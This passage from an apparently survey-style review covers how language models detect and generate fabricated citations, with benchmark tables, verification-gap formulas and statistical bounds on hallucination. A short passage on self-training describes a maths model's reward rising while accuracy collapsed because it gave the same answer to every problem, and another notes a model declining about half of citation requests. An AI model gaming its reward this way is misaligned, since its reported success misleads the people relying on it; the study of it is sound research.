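| Model, closed-book | Faulty entries caught (%) | Real entries rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.4 | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6 | 15.4 |
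| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7 | 22.8 |
| Mistral Large | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.0 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1 | 70.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught almost the same share of faulty entries, but DeepSeek also rejected seven in ten real entries. Using the models' stated confidence, Kim and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.927 for Claude and 0.609 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's median confidence was 0.95 for both correct and incorrect verdicts, so its confidence didn't help to tell them apart.

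Sonnet's score of 0.927 is higher than the 0.887 that GPT-4 reached in 2023, but the tasks differ too much to measure progress. GPT-4 was given only a title it had generated itself. Sonnet had more information, including authors, venue and year, but many of the errors it had to find were small. The main comparison also leaves out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so it may understate what newer models can do.

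Small models still do badly. Four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters rejected 94% to 98% of the real entries. They caught nearly every faulty entry only because they flagged almost everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 44.4% of real entries.

Surface features don't seem to explain the good results. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on eight such features, including title length and number of authors, and it was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for always guessing "faulty". The best models therefore probably use what they have learned about particular papers. The errors models missed most often fit this explanation. The median model caught only 52% of entries that paired a real title with another paper's authors and 67% of those that changed a word or two of a real title, but at least 81% of every other main type of error. Noticing the first two requires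 recalling the exact title or authors, whereas an invented conference or a placeholder name looks wrong in itself.

Two parts of the benchmark test more directly whether models recognise invented references. One is a group of 90 faulty entries written by language models, mostly GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 caught 65.6% of them, compared with 84.6% of the entries altered by a program. Since it also rejected 41.1% of real entries, it was only moderately better than chance at telling these inventions from real papers. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 also caught a smaller share of them than of the altered entries, so the difficulty isn't limited to a model judging its own work. But the researchers had asked GPT-5.1 for fictional papers, and it may have produced more careful fakes than it does when a user asks for real papers.

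The other is a set of 341 journal citations that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for short literature reviews on 42 topics. Two researchers, William Walters and Esther Wilder, checked them by hand. Of these, 139 are fabricated, 30 cite a real article with a wrong title, journal or author list, and 172 are sound. Excluding the 15 citations it was uncertain about, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 96.1% of the fabricated ones and rejected 5.8% of the sound ones. GPT-5.1 caught 96.4% but rejected 28.5% of the sound citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 34.5% and rejected 2.9%. Qwen3-235B caught all the fabrications but rejected 86.0% of the sound citations.

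Sonnet's result is the best evidence here that a current model can recognise from memory citations that other models actually invented, though those models are much older. Sonnet caught 94% of GPT-3.5's faulty citations but only 58% of GPT-4's, because GPT-4 fabricated fewer works and more often attached the wrong details to real ones. Agrawal and colleagues asked a model about references it had just invented in answer to an ordinary request, and neither part of the benchmark repeats that test.

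Models also have trouble with recent papers, because a model that has never come across a real paper has little basis for telling it from an invented one. Kim and colleagues tested this with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1 rejected 75.9% of them, up from 41.1% on the older papers, and eight of the twelve models rejected between 59.5% and 88.7%. Only Sonnet 4.6 (12.0%) and Opus 4.7 (7.3%) did about as well as on older papers. Their training data was among the most recent in the group, so they may have seen the papers. A separate test of Opus 4.7's recall suggested that memory doesn't fully explain its result, but Kim and colleagues treat this as preliminary.

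All these percentages depend on the details of the test. Rewording the prompt alone changed a model's false-rejection rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Opus 4.7 rejected 7.2% of the real entries in the main set in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, with the same model name and prompt.

### Verification by lookup

Access to databases, which should remove the dependence on memory, helped both GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 catch more errors on the benchmark's main set. But Sonnet also rejected far more real papers, while GPT-5.1's false-rejection rate rose only slightly from an already high 41.1%.

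| Verifier with lookup | Faulty entries caught (%) | Real entries rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the DOI works | 21.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.1 with searches of Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv | 96.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.1, free to call bibtex-updater | 98.0 | 47.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, free to call bibtex-updater | 99.0 | 43.1 |
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0 | 5.1 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unresolved entries | 99.0 | 3.7 |

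Checking DOIs catches few faulty entries, because many have no DOI or have one that works. Reizinger's program bibtex-updater uses fixed rules to compare each part of an entry with several databases. He and his colleagues developed it alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper limit on what similar tools would achieve elsewhere.

In May 2026, Sonnet 4.6 rejected 12.7% of real entries when working from memory, and more than three times as many when it could call the program. Kim and colleagues put this increase down to the models' tendency to flag an entry as soon as a single search found nothing, even though real papers are often missing from one database or another.

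To test this explanation, the researchers removed the language model and applied fixed rules to searches of Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Flagging an entry if any of the three lacked its title caught 83.5% of faulty entries but also rejected 72.9% of real ones. Flagging it only if all three lacked the title reduced those figures to 25.1% and 4.9%. The second rule caught fewer faulty entries because many of them have a real title and an error elsewhere. Catching those requires comparing the authors, venue and identifier with the record as well.

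The two-stage arrangement in the last row of the table avoids most of the false rejections by leaving fewer entries to the model. Bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 entries and passed only the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6. Kim and colleagues then counted any entry that neither could resolve as faulty. GPT-5.1 also did well on the citations from ChatGPT when it could call bibtex-updater, rejecting only 4.5% of the sound ones. Those were journal articles that the databases cover thoroughly, so the searches usually returned a result.

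Even the best of these verifiers would raise many false alarms where faulty references are rare. Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic rate of faulty references in conference submissions. At that rate, only about 10% of Sonnet 4.6's closed-book flags would be correct, compared with about 25% of bibtex-updater's and roughly 35% of the two-stage arrangement's. Even with the two-stage arrangement, a person would have to check every flag.

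## How the gap is measured and where it disappears

When Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4 for references, 53.2% of the titles it gave were real, and its answers about whether those titles existed had an AUC of 0.887. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't measure the gap between verification and generation, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while the share of real titles can be as low as 0%. When researchers put both tasks on a common scale, they sometimes find a large gap and sometimes none.

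### Why the two scores cannot be subtracted

Guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of real and invented papers, but almost nothing on an open request for citations. A model with no information about a field therefore has an apparent gap of about 50 points, although it can't distinguish real papers from invented ones. A model with information about every paper would score 100% on both tasks and have no gap, so subtracting one score from the other tends to give the largest gaps to the models with the least information.

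In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested three OpenAI and three Google models on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Each model had to answer an open question about each fact, accept the right answer when shown it, and reject a wrong one. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest OpenAI model, got essentially none of the open questions right and correctly judged the answers it was shown 39% of the time. The difference between the two scores, 39 points, is the largest of the six models, even though the model's judgements were less accurate than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

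Refusals also inflate the measured gap, because they count as wrong answers. GPT-5.4 nano declined most open questions about the less widely reported facts, but none of the six models declined to judge a candidate. Training a model to decline when unsure could therefore widen its gap without improving its verification. Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half of the citation requests in the 26-model test, would be hard to score fairly this way.

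### A correction for guessing

Davidson and colleagues define the two abilities as follows:

U_G = E[ P(y\* | x, r) ]

U_V = E[ (1 − α) · P(yes | x, r, y\*) + α · P(no | x, r, ỹ) ]

U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

The question supplies a subject x and a relation r, such as France and its capital. The right answer is y\* (Paris), ỹ is a plausible wrong answer (London), and E is the average over all the facts in the test. Generation utility, U_G, is the chance that the model writes the right answer. Verification utility, U_V, is the chance that it judges a candidate answer correctly when a share α of the candidates (the base rate) is wrong. The last line subtracts the score of a judge who always gives whichever verdict is more often correct.

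For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, so U_G is 0.50. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. With equal numbers of true and false candidates, U_V is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.84, and U′_V is 0.84 − 0.50 = 0.34.

If only one candidate in ten is wrong, U_V is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.808, and U′_V drops to −0.092. A user who believed every score would then be right more often than one who followed GPT-5.4's verdicts. Solving for α shows the verdicts beat a fixed answer only when between about 19% and 87% of the candidates are wrong.

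DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected far more real entries than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the citation benchmark of Kim and colleagues. By the same calculation, Sonnet's verdicts beat accepting every entry once about 15% of entries are faulty, while DeepSeek's do so only once about 44% are. The formula treats false acceptance and false rejection as equally bad, so an editor who would spend an hour to avoid printing one invented reference might use either model when a smaller share of entries is faulty.

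Davidson and colleagues show why verification is useful with a dispute between Alice and Bob over the score of one of these 2013 games. Alice is right. If they ask GPT-5.4 for the score, it gives the right one half the time. If they instead ask it to judge each claim separately, it accepts only Alice's in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), only Bob's in 2.4%, both in about 10% and neither in 17.6%. It therefore accepts exactly one claim in about 73% of cases, and that claim is the right one about 97% of the time. These figures assume that the two verdicts are independent, which they may not be.

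Even the corrected score, U′_V, can't be compared directly with U_G. On a balanced test, U′_V can't exceed 0.5, while U_G can reach 1, so a model with perfect knowledge would appear worse at verification than at generation. Doubling U′_V fixes this. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest at random, U_V is k + (1 − k)/2, which makes k equal to 2U_V − 1. For the 2013 games, k is 0.68, so the gap between recognising and producing the right score is 18 points, compared with 34 when U_G is subtracted from U_V.

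### Choosing among a model's own answers

Another way to put both tasks on one scale is to have the model produce several answers and then choose among them. Saunders and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of this kind in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They compared the average quality of a single answer with the quality of the best of several, chosen either by a model trained to judge answers or by the seriousness of the faults identified in the model's written critiques. On simple tasks such as addition and alphabetising, selecting by critique gave better answers than using the trained judge. But a person had checked whether each critique was valid, so this method relied on human help.

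Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a general definition:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

The gap is the accuracy a model gains by filtering its own answers. A generator, f, produces answers with average accuracy J(f). A verifier, g, gives each answer a score, û_g, and a rule, w, discards the answers with low scores. The remaining answers have average accuracy J(f[w(û_g)]). When f and g are the same model, the gap is J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f). A verifier that scored answers at random would leave accuracy unchanged on average, so a gap of zero means the model's scores don't help it filter its answers.

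The illustrative check from the previous section, which catches 80% of fabricated titles and rejects 20% of real ones, would raise the share of GPT-4's titles that are real from 53.2% to about 82%, a gap of 29 points. That example filters one pooled list, whereas Song and colleagues filter the answers to each question separately. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, filtering can't improve its accuracy on that question.

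Another measure, the relative gap, divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. A model that goes from 98% to 99% on a question has gained one percentage point but removed half of its errors.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, use a simpler measure. They have a model generate several answers, show it the whole set and ask it to pick the best. The gap is the average score of the answers it picks minus the average score of answers picked at random from the same sets.

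Davidson and colleagues give another version of the gap for a model's own answers, which needs more care to interpret. They set α to the model's error rate, 1 − U_G, and subtract U_G from the resulting verification accuracy. A model that answers correctly 10% of the time and then rejects every answer it is shown would have a verification accuracy of 90% and a gap of 80 points, but filtering with its verdicts would leave no answers.

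### Easy and hard wrong answers

Every verification score depends on which wrong answers the test includes. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than "London". Rejecting "Banana" only requires knowing that a capital is a city, while rejecting "London" requires knowing something about France or London.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Jiang and colleagues replaced a model's own wrong answers with correct answers to other questions, so a question about a person might come with a place or a historical event as a wrong candidate. Choosing among the candidates then beat generating an answer by a large margin, although it had brought little or no benefit with the original candidates. On school maths problems, multiplying or dividing the wrong answers by 100 also improved the models' choices.

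More recent models show the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues asked models from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families whether a given song held a given position in the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, in a given week. Some of the wrong candidates were random top-ten songs, and others had held the same position up to five weeks earlier or later. The models rejected the songs from nearby weeks less often than the random ones, especially when the songs were one week away.

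A model's own errors are probably the hardest answers for it to judge. It wrote "London" because its weights made that answer likely, and the same weights then produce the verdict. An error introduced by a program or another model didn't come from those weights. Song and colleagues also found that errors become harder to detect as the model making them improves. When they kept the verifier fixed and used larger generators, the benefit of filtering shrank.

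The experiment by Agrawal and colleagues was demanding because each model judged titles that it had just invented. A benchmark built by altering real citations can be easier or harder, depending on the alteration. A placeholder name such as "Firstname Lastname" is easy to spot, while a real title with another paper's authors is more plausible and so harder to recognise as false.

Using a second model as the judge doesn't fully avoid the problem, since models make some of the same errors. In the basketball test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false score in 17.2% of cases, more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In the share index test, they did so in only 3.0% of cases, but that was more than three times the rate expected by chance.

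Agreement between a model's answers can also stop being a sign that they are true. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model without an answer key. For each problem, they sampled 32 solutions, treated the most common final answer as correct and rewarded the solutions that agreed with it. At its peak, accuracy on new problems had roughly doubled. With longer training on one set of problems, however, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. Agrawal and colleagues didn't train GPT-4 to agree with itself, so their indirect query avoids this failure. But rewarding a model for naming the same authors every time could teach it to invent them consistently.

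### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Davidson and colleagues argue that there are at least three kinds of generation-verification gap, and that the common comparison to a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check covers only one of them.

A computational gap arises when finding a solution takes more work than checking one. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution to a "yes" case that quickly. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP aren't in P, though nobody has proved it. Sudoku on grids of any size is a standard example. Filling in a large grid may take a long search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and block.

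A finished sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it, but a citation does not. The words "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis" are not enough to establish whether a paper with that title exists. A model checking the citation from memory must have learned something about the paper, just as a model generating it must. The P versus NP comparison therefore gives no reason to expect a gap for citations. Looking the citation up is more like checking a sudoku, because an outside record supplies the missing evidence.

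A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. It may have other causes, such as recognition needing less exposure to the fact during training than recall does. Researchers can check answers to factual questions against known facts and can sometimes trace a fact to particular training documents, which is rarely possible for a skill such as solving equations.

An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising good work and producing it. Many people can tell that Shakespeare wrote well without being able to write like him, and language models sometimes prefer a stronger model's output to their own. These judgments can't be checked against an answer key. Choosing the most fitting reference for a passage takes some of this judgment, but whether the reference exists is a question of fact.

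### What earlier models gained from checking themselves

Song and colleagues (2024) tested several families of open-weight models on factual and computational tasks. They tested the models straight after pretraining to avoid confusing the effects of verification with those of post-training. Each model produced 128 answers per question and then judged each one.

For the factual test, Song and colleagues used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions. The verification score was the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct" when shown an answer. Alibaba's largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered correctly 41.45% of the time. Keeping its highest-scoring answers raised this by 0.28 percentage points, while using a fixed cut-off lowered it by 0.05. The largest gain for any Qwen2 model was 0.79 points. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a model either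 has learned a fact or hasn't, so checking its own answer adds almost nothing.

Song and colleagues' computational test used 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen2 model solved 8.82% of them, and filtering its solutions added 16.99 percentage points, nearly tripling its accuracy. The three smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing. A particular model can be unable to check a puzzle that is easy to check in theory, and Song and colleagues suggest that the small models had seen plenty of checked maths problems in training but few checked sudokus. On ordinary maths problems, most medium-sized and large models benefited from filtering. But when the researchers repeatedly retrained each model on its own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

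Jiang and colleagues looked at a wider range of tasks and included models with post-training, up to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The tasks were school maths, general knowledge, questions that invite common misconceptions, and following instructions. In 54 of 56 comparisons, a model's choice among its own answers was not significantly better than a random choice. Some results from the general-knowledge test, TriviaQA, show the range:

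| Model | Random answer correct (%) | Chosen answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.9 | 80.1 |

Only the gains for Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were statistically significant. The other 54 results don't prove that verification and generation were equally good, because Jiang and colleagues started by assuming that verification was no better and tested whether the data overturned that assumption. The instruction-following test had only 160 items, so small advantages could have gone undetected. For the strongest models, verification scored slightly higher than generation on nearly every task, so the advantage may have been real but small.

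Two older models, Google's Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, did better, gaining between 4.2 and 6.0 points on the two question-answering tests. Their developers had pretrained them to restore missing or corrupted text, not only to predict the next token. Jiang and colleagues suspect that next-token training is partly responsible for the other models' weak results, but they warn that the Flan models also differed in their training data and other ways.

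Choosing among several answers to a question can help only when some are right and others are wrong, so a small gain from choosing doesn't always mean poor judgment. Both studies generated answers at a fairly low temperature, which tends to make them alike.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied a harder task, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer to a reasoning problem without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct themselves, and their accuracy sometimes fell. Revision requires a model to find an error and then write a better answer, so it can fail even when the model correctly identifies the error.

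### Why two studies disagree about facts

Song and colleagues concluded that there is no significant gap on factual questions. Davidson and colleagues disagree, and propose that the gap depends on how widely a fact appears in the training data. Models can neither recognise nor produce rare facts, and can do both with common ones. The gap exists only for facts in between, which models can recognise but not yet produce.

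The researchers' tests support this pattern. Models did best on recent values of the share index, which the press covers heavily, and worst on old lottery numbers, with basketball scores in between. As coverage increased, the gap opened and then closed, as expected, and training experiments with made-up facts showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the facts in Natural Questions are well covered.

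That can't be the whole explanation, since the largest Qwen2 model got 59% of its answers wrong. Its average gap could still be close to zero if most of the questions concerned facts it had learned either very well or not at all. The two studies also measured different things. Suppose a model gives "London" in all 128 attempts but would answer "yes" if somebody suggested "Paris". Davidson and colleagues' test includes "Paris" as a candidate, so it detects this ability. Song and colleagues showed the model only its own answers, so this ability would not add to their gap.

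Both results can therefore be right, because one concerns a user who brings a claim from elsewhere and the other a model that tries to improve its own answers. Citation requests also have more possible correct answers than most factual questions. A topic may have hundreds of papers, so a list of five titles can easily contain both real and invented ones. A model that could tell them apart would improve the list, even if it couldn't improve its answer to a question with only one correct answer, such as the capital of France. This may be why GPT-4 could sort its references well in 2023, while models a year later gained so little on general-knowledge questions.

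Correcting for guessing narrows the disagreement further. The next table applies this correction to the averages that Davidson and colleagues published for their three sets of facts. The first three columns of figures are theirs, and the last two come from the formula 2U_V − 1. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Open questions correct | Verdicts correct | Simple difference | Verdicts, corrected for guessing | Corrected difference |
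|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 73 | 28 | 46 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 63 | 33 | 26 | −4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 39 | 39 | −22 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 18 | 66 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 20 | 64 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 31 | 34 | −2 |

For every model except GPT-5.4 nano, the corrected difference is between −4 and 2 points, and rounding alone could account for about a point. Davidson and colleagues report that smaller models have wider gaps, but after the correction this trend disappears or reverses.

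GPT-5.4 still has a corrected difference of 18 points on the 2013 basketball scores, so its average can only be near zero if the difference is negative for some other facts. The share index is probably one of them, because models answered most of those questions correctly and the false values were within 2% of the true ones. The correction is also crude, because it assumes that a model either knows a fact or guesses blindly. A model may instead remember that a team won easily and use this to reject a narrow defeat.

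### What reasoning changes

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. Whether this closes the gap depends on the task.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared judging single items with writing out a complete set. In the simplest test, a model saw 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either listed all the words that fitted the rule or judged the words one at a time. Both tasks used the same words and required no outside knowledge. The researchers scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fitting words that the model found with the share of its choices that were correct. Tossing a coin for each word would give the same expected score on either task, so one score can be subtracted from the other to measure the gap.

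When answering without reasoning, every model tested was better at judging than at listing. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 0.769 for judging and 0.483 for listing. In a similar test with numbers, it judged perfectly but scored 0.787 for listing.

The models could interpret the rules correctly. When the researchers asked the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to write a short program that applied the rule, the program's choices scored 0.999, while the model's own lists scored 0.259. Part of the problem was inaccurate copying, since 42% of the words the model listed in a follow-up test weren't among the 15 it had been shown. Results improved when a form with a tick box for every word replaced the free list, but ticking all the boxes at once still produced worse results than judging each word separately.

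Chen and colleagues then turned reasoning on for two newer models. They also tried a harder task, in which a model wrote tests to decide whether a computer program was correct. They compared the test results with the model's own judgments of the same programs.

| Task | Model | Reasoning | F1, writing the list or tests | F1, judging | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | GPT-5.1 | Off | 0.673 | 0.932 | 0.259 |
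| Word lists | GPT-5.1 | On | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.008 |
| Word lists | Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 0.881 | 0.961 | 0.080 |
| Word lists | Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 0.964 | 0.999 | 0.035 |
| Program tests | GPT-5.1 | Off | 0.558 | 0.867 | 0.309 |
| Program tests | GPT-5.1 | On | 0.477 | 0.918 | 0.441 |
| Program tests | Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 0.650 | 0.924 | 0.274 |
| Program tests | Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 0.864 | 0.960 | 0.096 |

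On the word lists, reasoning closed the gap for GPT-5.1 and nearly closed it for Claude Opus 4.8. A model that can write intermediate steps can apply the rule to each word in turn, which makes listing much the same task as judging. On the program tests, reasoning clearly helped Claude but not GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 appeared to do worse with reasoning, but with only 80 programming problems, that could be chance. Most of the faulty tests that models wrote rejected correct programs, because they contained wrong expected results or requirements that nobody had specified.

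Reasoning helped much less with factual recall. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning setting from low to medium, each model answered about the same share of open questions correctly. GPT-5.4 stayed at 45%, while its verdicts improved from 73% to 75% correct, partly because it answered yes more often. If a model doesn't remember the score of a basketball game, it can't work it out by reasoning, the way it can work out which words contain a double letter.

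A request for references partly resembles both kinds of task. As with the word lists, the model must produce a set of items and decide when to stop. But it isn't given candidates to choose from, and it can't derive the titles of real papers from a rule.

In their closest test, Chen and colleagues asked models for every English word with a given meaning and compared the answers with WordNet, a dictionary-like database. The largest Qwen2.5 model scored 0.191 for listing the words and 0.786 for judging them. WordNet lacks some genuine synonyms, so the listing score is too low, and the researchers don't treat the difference between the scores as a fair measure of the gap. But the model found only 58% of the words that WordNet does contain. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat this test with reasoning turned on.

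## The statistical argument that judging is easier than generating

The measured gap between judging and generating varies with the model and the task, but Kalai and colleagues tried to prove a relation between the two that holds for every base model (a model straight after pretraining). They reason that a model can't reliably write valid text unless it can, in effect, tell valid candidates from invalid ones, so a model that judges badly must write falsehoods at a certain rate. By this reasoning, hallucination results from classification errors, whose causes researchers have studied for decades.

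### The Is-It-Valid test

The proof begins with a finite set of plausible strings, divided into valid strings (V) and errors (E). For citations, V would contain references to works that exist, and E would contain equally plausible references to works that don't. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains only strings from V. Real training text also contains falsehoods, but they expect those to raise the error rate, so the minimum error rate for a model trained on error-free text should also hold for one trained on real text.

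For every string x, p(x) is the probability that it occurs in the source of the training text, and p̂(x), read "p-hat", is the probability that the model writes it. The model's error rate, err, is the sum of p̂(x) over all the strings in E, which is the share of the model's output that is false.

The judging task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, has equal numbers of valid and false strings. The valid ones come from the same source as the training text, so common facts turn up more often than rare ones. The false ones are drawn from E, with every error equally likely. Software reads p̂(x) from the model, instead of asking it for a yes or no, and accepts the string if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of strings in E. (A model that spread its whole output evenly over the errors would give each exactly 1/|E|.) The share of test items this rule misjudges is err_iiv.

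Birthdays are a simple example because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80% of the people in a test and gives all 365 dates the same probability for the other 20%. Each of those dates gets 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. The rule therefore rejects every wrong date, but it also rejects the right dates for the 20%. Half of the test items are right dates, so these mistakes are a tenth of the test and err_iiv is 0.10. When the same model has to supply the birthdays, it guesses for the 20% and gets nearly all of them wrong. Its error rate is just under 0.20, almost twice err_iiv.

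### A minimum error rate

Kalai and colleagues prove that for any base model:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because each kind of string makes up only half of the test. A false string that the rule wrongly accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv. But the model writes that string with a probability above 1/|E|, so the string adds more than twice as much to err.

The argument needs one more step to cover valid strings that are wrongly rejected. Suppose these make up 20% of the training text, and so 10% of the test. A model whose output resembles its training text would also produce strings below the threshold about 20% of the time. Few of these can be valid, and the rest must be errors, because there are only |V| valid strings and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

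Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| in this way. This ratio is 1/364 for birthdays, or 2/364 if "I don't know" also counts as valid. For citations it should be far smaller, since plausible false titles vastly outnumber real ones. For true-or-false questions it is 1, which makes this version of the bound useless.

The last term, δ, compares the model's output with the training text in one respect, the share of strings above the threshold:

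δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of strings with p̂(x) > 1/|E|

If 80% of the training text is above the threshold but only 78% of the output is, δ is 0.02. With that value, an err_iiv of 0.10 and a |V|/|E| of 1/364, at least 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.02, or about 18%, of the model's output must be false. If err_iiv is only 0.01, the sum is 0.02 − 0.003 − 0.02, which is slightly below zero, so the bound sets no minimum and the model's error rate could be zero or 50%.

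Doubling err_iiv also amounts to the correction for guessing that put Davidson and colleagues' verification and generation scores on a common scale. In Davidson and colleagues' notation, and leaving abstention aside, the bound becomes:

U_G ≤ 2U_V − 1 + |V|/|E| + δ

When the last two terms are small, generation can be at most slightly better than verification corrected for guessing, but it doesn't have to be worse. The model in the birthday example judges 90% of items correctly and supplies 80% of birthdays correctly. Correcting for guessing lowers the 90% to 80%, which removes the gap.

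### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a measure of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A small δ is a much weaker requirement, because it concerns only one threshold. A model can also meet it without knowing anything. If it gave every string the same probability, its δ would be zero, since no string would pass the threshold.

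Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Suppose strings above the threshold make up 80% of that text but only 70% of the model's output. Developers could lower the loss by multiplying the probabilities of those strings by a number slightly above 1 and rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier has size δ. So δ should be close to zero once small adjustments no longer lower the loss, provided the model is flexible enough to make this one.

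Anyone who can read a base model's probabilities could estimate δ by comparing real text with the model's own output. For citations, the threshold is the obstacle because it depends on the number of plausible references that don't exist, which nobody can count.

Post-training optimises for other goals and may leave δ large. Kalai and colleagues reprint calibration curves for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards, though Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on multiple-choice questions isn't the same as calibration of generated text. Most published fabrication rates are also for post-trained models. In Naboulsi's tests of open-weight models, post-training raised fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%. Some of that rise may reflect post-trained models citing more, but it is too large for an argument about pretraining to be the whole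 explanation.

### Facts that appear only once

An earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala covers arbitrary facts and gives a minimum error rate that researchers could in principle work out by counting. The proof uses a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

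The same estimate works for facts. If 20% of the statements in a training set concern facts that appear there exactly once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern facts that the training set lacks. Roughly the same share of a calibrated model's output will be statements that aren't in the training set. Among the possible statements of this kind, false ones vastly outnumber true ones, and the model has no way to distinguish them, so almost all of that output is false.

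Kalai and Vempala show that, for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 · |facts| / |possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

Here M is the share of statements whose fact appears once, and n is the size of the training set. The last two terms are negligible when the training set is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. Miscalibration is a stricter measure than δ because it compares the output with the source at many levels of probability.

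The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text is true, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The last assumption excludes facts with a pattern, such as the lunches of somebody who eats the same thing every day. Truth in this framework is also relative to the source, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain (*Innovation*, 2026). Citing a real paper that the source never mentions would count as a hallucination.

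Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated procedure that memorises everything it has seen, guesses the rest, and hallucinates at a rate of no more than M. It would be useless as a language model, but it shows that no general proof could give a much higher minimum hallucination rate.

Their later work with Nachum and Zhang derives a similar bound from the Is-It-Valid argument and allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer. With a billion training examples, 364 possible wrong answers to each question and 20% of examples about questions that are answered only once, the minimum error rate is about 0.19 − δ. With only 10,000 examples, the allowance for chance is so large that the bound gives no minimum.

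Kalai and Vempala conclude that the statistics don't force a model to invent titles, because even papers that are rarely or never cited usually appear in several places. Papers so new that other pages hadn't yet listed them might be exceptions. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause of invented references.

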